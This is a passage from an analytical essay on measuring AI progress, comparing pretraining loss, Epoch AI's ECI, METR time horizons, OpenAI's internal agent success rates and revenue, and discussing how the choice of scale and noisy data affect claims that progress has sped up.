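| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest pretraining loss of the four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3) but scored 12 points lower than o3. Loss still matters when models' later training is more similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher.

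Anthropic's Sonnet models also improved while their loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the ECI (3.6 is the informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5). The ten-point gain took eight months, a rate of 15 points a year, which is close to the pace of the industry's ECI frontier at the time.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

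### Capability at a fixed perplexity

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability grows when loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose base models were also available. They range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on text from after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this equation:

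ECI = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain in ECI score at a fixed base-model perplexity. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The equation explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

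Ivanov also tested whether the kind of text mattered. Perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly, and the main result barely changed with the kind of text used. This weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's use of code, but only indirectly, because OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than these developers did. Only the loss of OpenAI's own models on other text could settle whether the objection holds.

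The 52% does not cleanly measure progress from reinforcement learning, because the release date stands in for everything that improved without lowering perplexity, including better tools for running the models and training aimed at particular benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of that kind of training, which would make the figure too high. The calculation also divides a trend among models of all sizes by a trend among the best ones, so the remaining 48% is not simply the share due to lower perplexity.

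The analysis also covers only 19 models and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the available machine. Restricting it to one developer changed the result more than the other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. One reason for caution is that almost all of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o3 came without a lower loss, a share far above 52%.

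### METR's explanation of the discrepancy

If loss were the main influence on capability, the index scores of OpenAI's models should have started rising faster in 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differed by 0.028 in loss and by ten points on ECI. At that rate, the fall of 0.110 in loss from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra should have added about 39 points, even without better reinforcement learning, but ECI rose by 19. This estimate is crude because one pair of models cannot provide a reliable conversion, but the gap is large.

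The METR note of 5 December, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposes that capability depends on how well the base model predicts text and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens. A model that uses them well keeps improving its answer as it writes more, by checking its work or trying another approach. Both abilities raise a model's ECI and MCI scores. METR thinks the balance between the two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

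Made-up numbers show how the two could offset each other.

| Points added to the index | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From better prediction | 3 | 12 |
| From better use of output tokens | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 |

The contribution from prediction quadruples, but the index rises at the same pace. The weakness of this explanation is that it requires the contribution from reinforcement learning to shrink just as the one from prediction grows. That could happen if developers had already made the easiest gains from reinforcement learning, but METR presents the idea only as a possibility, in a note that received less review than its full reports.

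*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower base perplexity do better without written reasoning. OpenAI's research found the same pattern. Epoch AI found that progress did not speed up around 2024 on an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no external tools, although it did speed up on less restricted measures. But limiting attempts and tools is different from limiting how much a model writes.

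A study of smaller models suggests that the two abilities can develop separately. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty. Larger models solved more problems, but the output needed to reach a correct answer grew with difficulty in much the same way at every size. However, these models all learned to reason from the outputs of the same larger model, which may explain this similarity.

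The most direct test would be to run OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 on the same tasks with several fixed limits on output, from no written reasoning to very long outputs. If METR is right, scores without written reasoning should start improving faster in early 2026, as loss did, and the gain from longer outputs should have grown quickly in 2024 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards. If scores without written reasoning show no such acceleration, the explanation fails, and a fault in the loss measurements or a peculiarity of OpenAI's code becomes more likely.

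Anthropic's models would provide a second test. nostalgebraist suggests that the index trend for Claude models may have steepened later than OpenAI's because Anthropic gained later from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the benefit these models get from longer outputs should have started to grow faster in late 2025, whether or not their pretraining loss also began to fall at a different rate.

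## Test tasks compared with real work

Programs calculate nearly all the measures described so far. A program can calculate pretraining loss from just a text and a model's predictions. ECI and time horizons depend almost entirely on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, such as answering a mathematics problem or writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Benchmark builders favour such tasks because checking them takes little work and leaves little room for argument.

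Developers also favour tasks that can be scored, because reinforcement learning needs a score to reward an answer. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

The easiest tasks to test are also the easiest to train on, so every test-based measure may overstate progress for the same reason. If so, agreement between ECI and time horizons is weak evidence about work in general, just as averaging GDP and GDI cannot remove an error in the price index used to adjust both. Reweighting the benchmarks in an AI index wouldn't help either, because work that no benchmark covers would still have a weight of zero.

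The size of the bias depends on how far training on verifiable tasks also improves other work. Suppose a model's judgement about research ideas improves by half a point for every point it gains on a benchmark index. If the index rises by 16 points a year, judgement rises by 8. If the index then rises by 32 points a year, judgement rises by 16, so the index overstates the rate of improvement but correctly shows that it doubled. The index would wrongly show judgement accelerating if developers doubled the index's pace by training harder on coding while judgement still gained 8 points a year. That is a realistic possibility, since Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in coding and mathematics.

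### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

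These results show a performance gap between test tasks and real work, but they are weaker evidence about the rate of progress. A year ago, METR described the best models' work on evaluation design as "clearly below the bar". It now describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That is a clear improvement, although a model can apparently reach METR's bar without designing anything METR's staff would use.

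Two verbal grades can't show how fast AI is improving, because nobody knows whether the difference between them corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon or five. Expert scoring is also slow, and experts may become stricter as they see better designs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The standard of comparison differs as well. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so an evaluation is useful to them only if it meets the standard of an experienced team. METR's time horizons, by contrast, compare models with skilled people who are new to the project. Some of the gap between coding and judgement may come from this difference.

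In an earlier experiment, METR's *Research Update* (2025), both people and automatic tests scored AI's work on 18 real issues from two open-source software projects, one with 8 million lines of code and the other with 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. AI did much worse when people judged its work, and easier tasks cannot explain the difference because the issues were the same. METR selected only issues for which the original author had written tests, so even this sample favoured work that can be checked automatically. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether AI's scores from human judges are rising as fast as its test scores.

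### Research tasks inside OpenAI

A company can avoid choosing test tasks by recording what happens to the work its staff give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
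|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Assuming each task's length is the geometric midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours), each month has two points, the minimum needed to determine a curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
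| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two doubling times differ almost fourfold even though they come from the same four percentages. In log-odds, agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon, as in METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

The 80% horizons are also much less certain, because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months. The 50% horizon would barely change. The 50% horizon doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's current figure of 3.6 months but faster than its 2025 estimate of seven months.

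OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, and success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If researchers assigned equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If three quarters were inference and serving tasks, the rate would fall to 38.5%, even though agents were no worse at either type.

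Changes in delegation could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides improvement. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents usually fail and do those themselves, which raises the rate even if the agents haven't improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could measure the change in ability by running its March and October agents on the same sample of past assignments.

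Verifiability alone also doesn't explain the spread from 79% to 25%, so it is only one of the things that affect how hard real work is for AI. Agents did badly on serving code, which developers can test automatically, but did well at monitoring a training run, which requires some judgement about what counts as a problem. Serving tasks may have been longer, or may have required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

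OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with agents. The question was hypothetical, and the calculation assumes output is proportional to headcount. But the answer reflects all of a researcher's work, including the parts no program can score.

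Spending on agents is a weaker indicator. The median researcher's agent use in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Spending measures an input, and it rises whenever staff switch to a more expensive model.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues that internal results like these show that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He uses the correlation between ECI scores and METR's horizons to estimate an 80% horizon for the models OpenAI and Google were using. He divides each estimate by the 80% horizon on that company's own work, which gives the ratios of 33 and 41. The forecast scenario *AI 2027*, which extrapolated from METR's trend, does worse, with ratios of 111 and 114.

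Naam gets his largest ratios by using the best model available from any company. He infers a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since the two bands above give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

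Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon looks too high. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and almost 14 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratio for the newest models falls in that range, their 80% horizons are between two and five hours, which is about 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. METR's newer tasks may not be comparable with those behind Naam's conversion, but much of his largest ratio appears to come from inferring horizons from ECI instead of measuring them.

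In an addendum, Naam responds to the objection that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and the November measurements support that objection. They affect the 33-fold ratio less directly, because it uses the horizons of particular OpenAI models rather than the frontier's.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares work inside OpenAI with the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold ratio, which uses OpenAI's models on both sides.

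Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission he calls irresponsible. More disclosure might not settle the matter, because METR, which saw confidential evidence at Anthropic, reports that much of what the company redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Research often involves trying ideas that turn out not to work, and a request may depend on data or permissions that the agent doesn't have. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and any real agent would have an 80% horizon close to zero.

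Removing that fifth of the tasks would raise October's success rates from 46% to 57.5% and from 35% to about 44%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of nearly three at the 80% level. Even if half of all the tasks were impossible, the factor would be about 16, still less than 33.

The two measures may also differ in whose time they count, which could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers to the code, who in one comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI's bands may instead reflect how long its own researchers would need. If so, METR's 27 hours would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours for an insider, a range that includes OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The match is rough because METR's comparison covered only a few problems. Still, AI could perform as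 METR's tests predict and look far weaker on a company's own estimates of task length.

Naam's practical warning holds whichever explanation is right. A manager would be badly wrong to read "27 hours" as the length of assignment to give an agent, because OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends heavily on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's horizon doubled in about five months between March and October. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the gap between them doubles in about 13 months. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon has an estimated doubling time of 19 months, so the gap would double in four or five months, assuming METR's 80% horizon grows as fast as its 50% horizon. Naam uses the 80% rate, which is reasonable for anyone who needs reliable agents, but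 a slow trend at 80% is not good evidence that AI is improving slowly at everything.

### Revenue and software output

Revenue covers work that no benchmark includes, because customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd calls it his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026 he reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

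This apparent acceleration can occur even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 that grows 3.5 times a year, while Anthropic starts with revenue of 1 that grows 10 times a year.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
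| 2 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1 times |
| 3 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9 times |
| 4 | 428.8 | 1,000 | 1,428.8 | 6.4 times |

Total revenue growth speeds up only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd therefore thought the important question was whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI. If it could, industry revenue would really have accelerated.

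Revenue also depends on prices and on the supply of computing power. Competition from open models can keep prices well below the value customers receive, so a price war could reduce revenue even as AI became more useful. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times, which Todd thought unsustainable partly because there was too little computing power to meet demand. If a chip shortage slowed revenue growth, the slowdown would not show whether the models were improving more slowly.

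For that reason, Todd also watches the price of computing power. It had usually fallen by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. More useful AI would raise the price because each chip could do more valuable work. But a delay in building data centres would raise it too, so the price is most informative alongside supply figures.

Software output is closer to the work that AI is supposed to speed up. It can still rise much less than coding speed does, because writing code is only part of making a product.

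Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 13% of the original time, while design, review and testing still take 64%. The release needs 77% of the original time, so the team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would rise by only 56% unless the other stages also sped up. A large improvement in a model's coding could therefore lead to a much smaller increase in releases.

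Release counts give a small fix the same weight as a new program. Downloads are closer to what users value, but they also depend on marketing and on how much new software people have time to try. A single measurement of AI's effect on output does not show how fast AI is improving, even if the effect is large. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement with successive generations of models.

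The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code ship products only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. If he is right, that work would still limit output even after AI had automated all the measured tasks.

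Narayanan also warns that individual scientists can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, partly because researchers who use the same AI models may end up with similar ideas. Scientific progress often becomes clear only in retrospect, so the most important research outcomes take the longest to measure.

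## Why a rate of progress depends on the scale

On Epoch AI's chart, the ECI frontier rises in a nearly straight line. METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, curve steeply upwards. The two charts cover many of the same models, and much of the difference in shape comes from the units on the vertical axis. Whether AI progress looks steady, explosive or slowing therefore depends partly on the scale.

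### Order, difference and ratio

An ordinal scale shows only which of two things is greater. Finishing places in a race show which of two runners was faster, but not whether they finished a second or a minute apart.

An interval scale also shows the size of differences. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water.

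A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples make sense. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, and the ratio is the same in feet.

A rate of progress is a difference in capability divided by time, so it needs at least an interval scale. So does a speed-up, which compares two rates. Epoch AI treats ECI as an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive whether it starts from 100 or 140. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another needs a ratio scale. ECI has no true zero, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

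### One series with three shapes

Suppose the best model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. METR's formula also gives each model's chance of completing a one-hour task. If the curve's slope is 1, that chance is *h*/(*h* + 1), where *h* is the horizon in hours.

| Year | Horizon in hours | Doublings since year 1 | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
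| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 94% |

The horizon grows by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours, so progress seems to speed up. The number of doublings rises by one every year, so progress seems steady. The chance of success rises by 17, 13, 9 and then 5 percentage points, so progress seems to slow down. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and anyone who knows one column can calculate the other two.

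Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Both descriptions are correct, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year multiplies its odds by about 1.8 every year.

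### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure can show the true shape of the progress curve. Lewis starts from the need for an interval scale, then distinguishes two requirements: a score has to reflect the skill tested, and that skill has to reflect what people mean by capability.

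Scores can still put people in the right order when both links are loose. A student who beats another on a maths test, for example, is probably better at maths. But scores show the size of the difference only if both links are nearly exact, as they are for sprinters, since someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast. Faster footballers also tend to be better players, but the links are not exact enough for sprint times to show how much better one player is than another.

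In ECI, the spacing between models depends on the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes. On that curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark counts as twice the gain of going from 27% to 50%. Other curves fit the data about as well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis notes that the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. Lewis considers the choice of curve fairly minor, because most reasonable curves give a similar overall trend. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape matters more, because without it the scores determine only the order of the models.

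Even if that assumption were true, ECI would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and equal gains in benchmark performance need not be equal gains in capability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the early estimates. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no special explanation, because there is no reason to expect the size of an ECI step to match how large it seems to people.

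Pretraining loss has a clearer unit and a true zero, which a model would reach if it predicted every token with certainty. Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to intelligence, so reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever.

The size of a speed-up in loss also depends on the scale used. No model can reliably predict some tokens, such as an arbitrary variable name, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero. An analyst could therefore measure progress by how quickly the gap between a model's loss and that minimum shrinks in percentage terms. The table compares OpenAI's yearly progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 with its progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

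| Scale | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.7 times |
| Log-perplexity | 5.3 times |
| Logarithm of the gap to a floor of 0.6 | 8.1 times |
| Logarithm of the gap to a floor of 0.7 | 11 times |

Nobody knows the real floor for loss on OpenAI's code. Loss fell much faster in 2026 on all four scales, but the size of the speed-up varies more than twofold across them.

Time horizons have a familiar unit as well as a true zero, but Lewis doubts that hours are a unit of capability. On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each extra six percentage points of tasks completed. Lewis suggests that this exponential relationship comes from how long people took on METR's tasks. If the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Psychologists often model the time people take on test questions as growing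 exponentially with difficulty.

Treating hours as units of capability also leads to strange conclusions. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain between the two was larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would only mean that a model could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

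### Reasons to prefer one scale

Lewis accepts that people can rank some differences as well as levels. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similar judgements about AI can rule out absurd scales, such as ECI raised to the 250th power, but they are too coarse to show whether progress sped up by 40% or 90%.

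A scale on which the past trend is straight is practical for forecasters, because they can extend the trend with only a starting point and a slope. Prediction can also show whether a scale has the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether human time predicts AI success, and whether equal steps in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's scale fails the second check between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian's alternative predicted results on unseen tasks better. But good predictions cannot identify a single true scale, because an analyst who replaces hours with doublings throughout a forecast still predicts the same results on every task.

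Hours and money also matter outside the tests. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so doubling the horizon may have economic value even if it does not double intelligence. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care directly about unemployment or income. But economic measures such as AI companies' revenue can change while the models stay the same.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to build a ratio scale that doesn't depend on human test-takers. The test asks AI models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise. A smaller reference model is used to calculate the difficulty of each sequence in bits:

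difficulty = −log₂(probability of the description) + log₂(tokens needed to apply it)

The description used is the one with the lowest total, which here might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". If the reference model assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,024 after seeing the sequence, and needs 64 tokens to produce the continuation, the difficulty is 10 + 6 = 16 bits. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer. In a trial with 12 models, performance fell as difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the models' abilities, measured in bits, correlated with their ECI scores at 0.76.

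This scale has a true zero, and test designers can calculate an item's difficulty before any model has solved it. But it does not settle whether progress is linear or exponential. A model that goes from 20 bits to 40 has doubled its score, yet it can solve problems that need about a million times as much search.

A reader of Lewis's essay replied that temperature once had the same problem. Two kinds of thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. Physicists eventually developed a temperature scale that did not depend on the kind of thermometer. Lewis hopes for something similar in AI, but notes that researchers have few fixed points to calibrate against and that AI measures differ far more in shape than thermometers did.

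### Breaks that appear on several scales

Epoch AI found that progress on ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% six months later. An index of mathematics benchmarks that Epoch AI built also showed a speed-up. A distortion in ECI alone would not explain the speed-ups on the other two scales.

A sharp break is also harder to remove by rescaling than a gradual curve. If a smooth function *f* converts an old score *y* to a new one, the slope on the new scale is the old slope multiplied by *f*′(*y*), the steepness of *f* at that score. The score is almost the same just before and just after the break, so *f*′(*y*) cancels when we divide the later slope by the earlier one, and the speed-up is the same on both scales. In practice, analysts measure slopes over months or years, and scores change a great deal in that time, which is why OpenAI's speed-up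 differed between the four scales for loss.

The calculation also fails if the scale has a kink, and Lewis suspects that ECI and time horizons both do. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. Many also test the kind of reasoning that newer models were trained to do. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and horizons began growing faster at about the point where models moved from one set to the other. ECI and time horizons could therefore share a distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for ECI far from conclusive, because ECI's formula may already correct for sharper benchmarks.

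Comparing companies can help separate the two explanations. If ECI were stretched above a certain score, every company's trend would steepen as its models passed that score. But in nostalgebraist's record of each company, OpenAI's trend steepened when its best models scored around 130, and Anthropic's only when its models scored close to 150. A single stretch beginning at 130 cannot explain both changes. A shift towards reasoning benchmarks might explain both, because the companies expanded their reasoning training at different times.

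### Converting ECI points into doublings

When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's own guide to the index. This gives a simple conversion:

doubling time in months = 60 ÷ ECI points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a separate analysis, it found 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. More recent scores suggest about 17 points a year.

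| ECI points per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 months |
| 8 | 7.5 months |
| 14 | 4.3 months |
| 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 17 | 3.5 months |

The older pace of 8 ECI points a year matches METR's original doubling time of about seven months fairly well, and the newer pace of 15.5 points is close to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. At this conversion rate, a rise of 15.5 ECI points a year represents the same progress as time horizons growing more than eightfold a year, although the ECI figure sounds much more modest.

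The exchange rate between ECI points and time-horizon doublings can change when either measure does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24.2 ECI points apart in Epoch AI's data. They are 4.7 doublings apart on METR's original suite and 5.9 on Time Horizon 1.1, so a doubling corresponds to 5.1 ECI points on the old suite and 4.1 on the new one. Refitting ECI can also change the rate, and Epoch AI may change the two models that anchor the scale.

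The kind of progress matters too. A large advance in mathematics could raise ECI without lengthening METR's time horizons as much, because those are based mostly on software tasks. If each doubling of the time horizon had always gone with the same number of ECI points, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage in 2024. ECI sped up by 90% and time horizons by 40%, which implies that each doubling went with about a third more ECI points afterwards. Some of that difference may be noise, since Epoch AI found the breaks in the two trends six months apart.

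Converting a single model's score into a time horizon is riskier than converting a rate. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, or 4.8 doublings at 5 points each. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes, that implies a horizon of about 100 hours. It would be 57 hours at 6 points per doubling and 228 hours at 4. METR's highest measurement in November was 27 hours, but it used new tasks and may have been for a different model.

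### Findings that survive a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't change a ranking if the conversion keeps scores in the same order. It also doesn't change the date when a model first completes a particular task, such as proving a given theorem. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting models' chances of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against their release dates. The date when a model first has an even chance of completing a four-hour task is the same whether an analyst measures progress in hours or doublings.

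Delays between companies also don't depend on the scale. If one company reaches a given ECI score eight months after another, it is eight months behind on any rescaled version of the index. But a lead over the trend does depend on the scale. The claim that Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months relied on extending Anthropic's past trend to a score that none of its earlier models had reached. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so extending a straight line on each scale would give different dates for that score.

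The size of a speed-up also depends on the scale, so the claim that progress has doubled in pace is incomplete unless it specifies one. Even the claim that progress has sped up can be true on one scale and false on another, as the three columns of the five-year example show. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting dates instead, such as the month when a model will first complete a specific week-long software project.

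## Deciding whether progress has sped up

The claim that AI progress has sped up can mean that the industry's frontier is advancing faster or that one company's models are improving faster. People often also claim that AI caused the speed-up by helping with its own development. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the frontier advances no faster than before, and a real speed-up can have causes other than AI.

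All of these claims start with a bend in a line of scores, and random error alone can produce a convincing bend.

### How a false break arises

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the true ability of its models rises by exactly 10 points a year. Measurement error shifts each score by at most two points.

| Release | True ability | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 |
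| 2 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | 115 | 114 |
| 5 | 120 | 121 |
| 6 | 125 | 127 |

A single straight line fitted to the measured scores rises 10.2 points a year and typically misses them by 1.5 points. Separate lines for the first three releases and the last three typically miss by only 0.2 points. These lines rise 6 and 13 points a year, so an analyst who trusted the closer fit would report that the pace had more than doubled.

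Analysts often compare curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for each extra number needed to define it. In this example, BIC would still favour the two lines, because with only six scores the penalty is too small to outweigh their close fit.

Predicting new scores is a harder test than fitting past ones. The single line predicts 130.7 for the seventh model, whose true ability is 130. The later of the two lines predicts 133.7, so the two-line fit gives a worse forecast even though it matched the past scores best.

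The analyst in this example also split the scores where they seemed to bend, and choosing the date this way raises the risk of a false alarm. A test of one date chosen in advance might have a 5% risk. Ten independent tests at that standard would have about a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching for a date carries a lower risk than that, but still well above 5%.

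A recent break in the trend is especially hard to confirm. If a pace of 15 ECI points a year doubles, the frontier gains an extra 1.25 points a month. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the extra gain from two or three months of doubled progress could fall within the uncertainty of one model's score. Loss may be less noisy, but the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's curve depends on only 13 models.

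### The 2024 break in the industry's frontier

According to Epoch AI, progress in the ECI frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, and progress in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The slope before the ECI break depends on very few models. In the two years to April 2024, only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and an updated GPT-4 Turbo set new records, and the last two beat GPT-4 by less than 1.5 points. In the next 19 months, new records came on ten separate dates. The later slope is therefore much better established than the earlier one, and the 90% figure depends on both.

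Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the ECI break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview. A sudden jump in scores could explain the gap. Suppose the frontier rose by 6 points a year until September, jumped by just over three points, and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the steeper line would meet the older one in April. A fitted line that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to bend several months too early.

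### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A break date alone doesn't show that a bend describes progress better than a straight line or a smooth curve. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the coding benchmark that limits models to five attempts.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the score and *t* is the number of years since the first model in the data.

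| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new pace |
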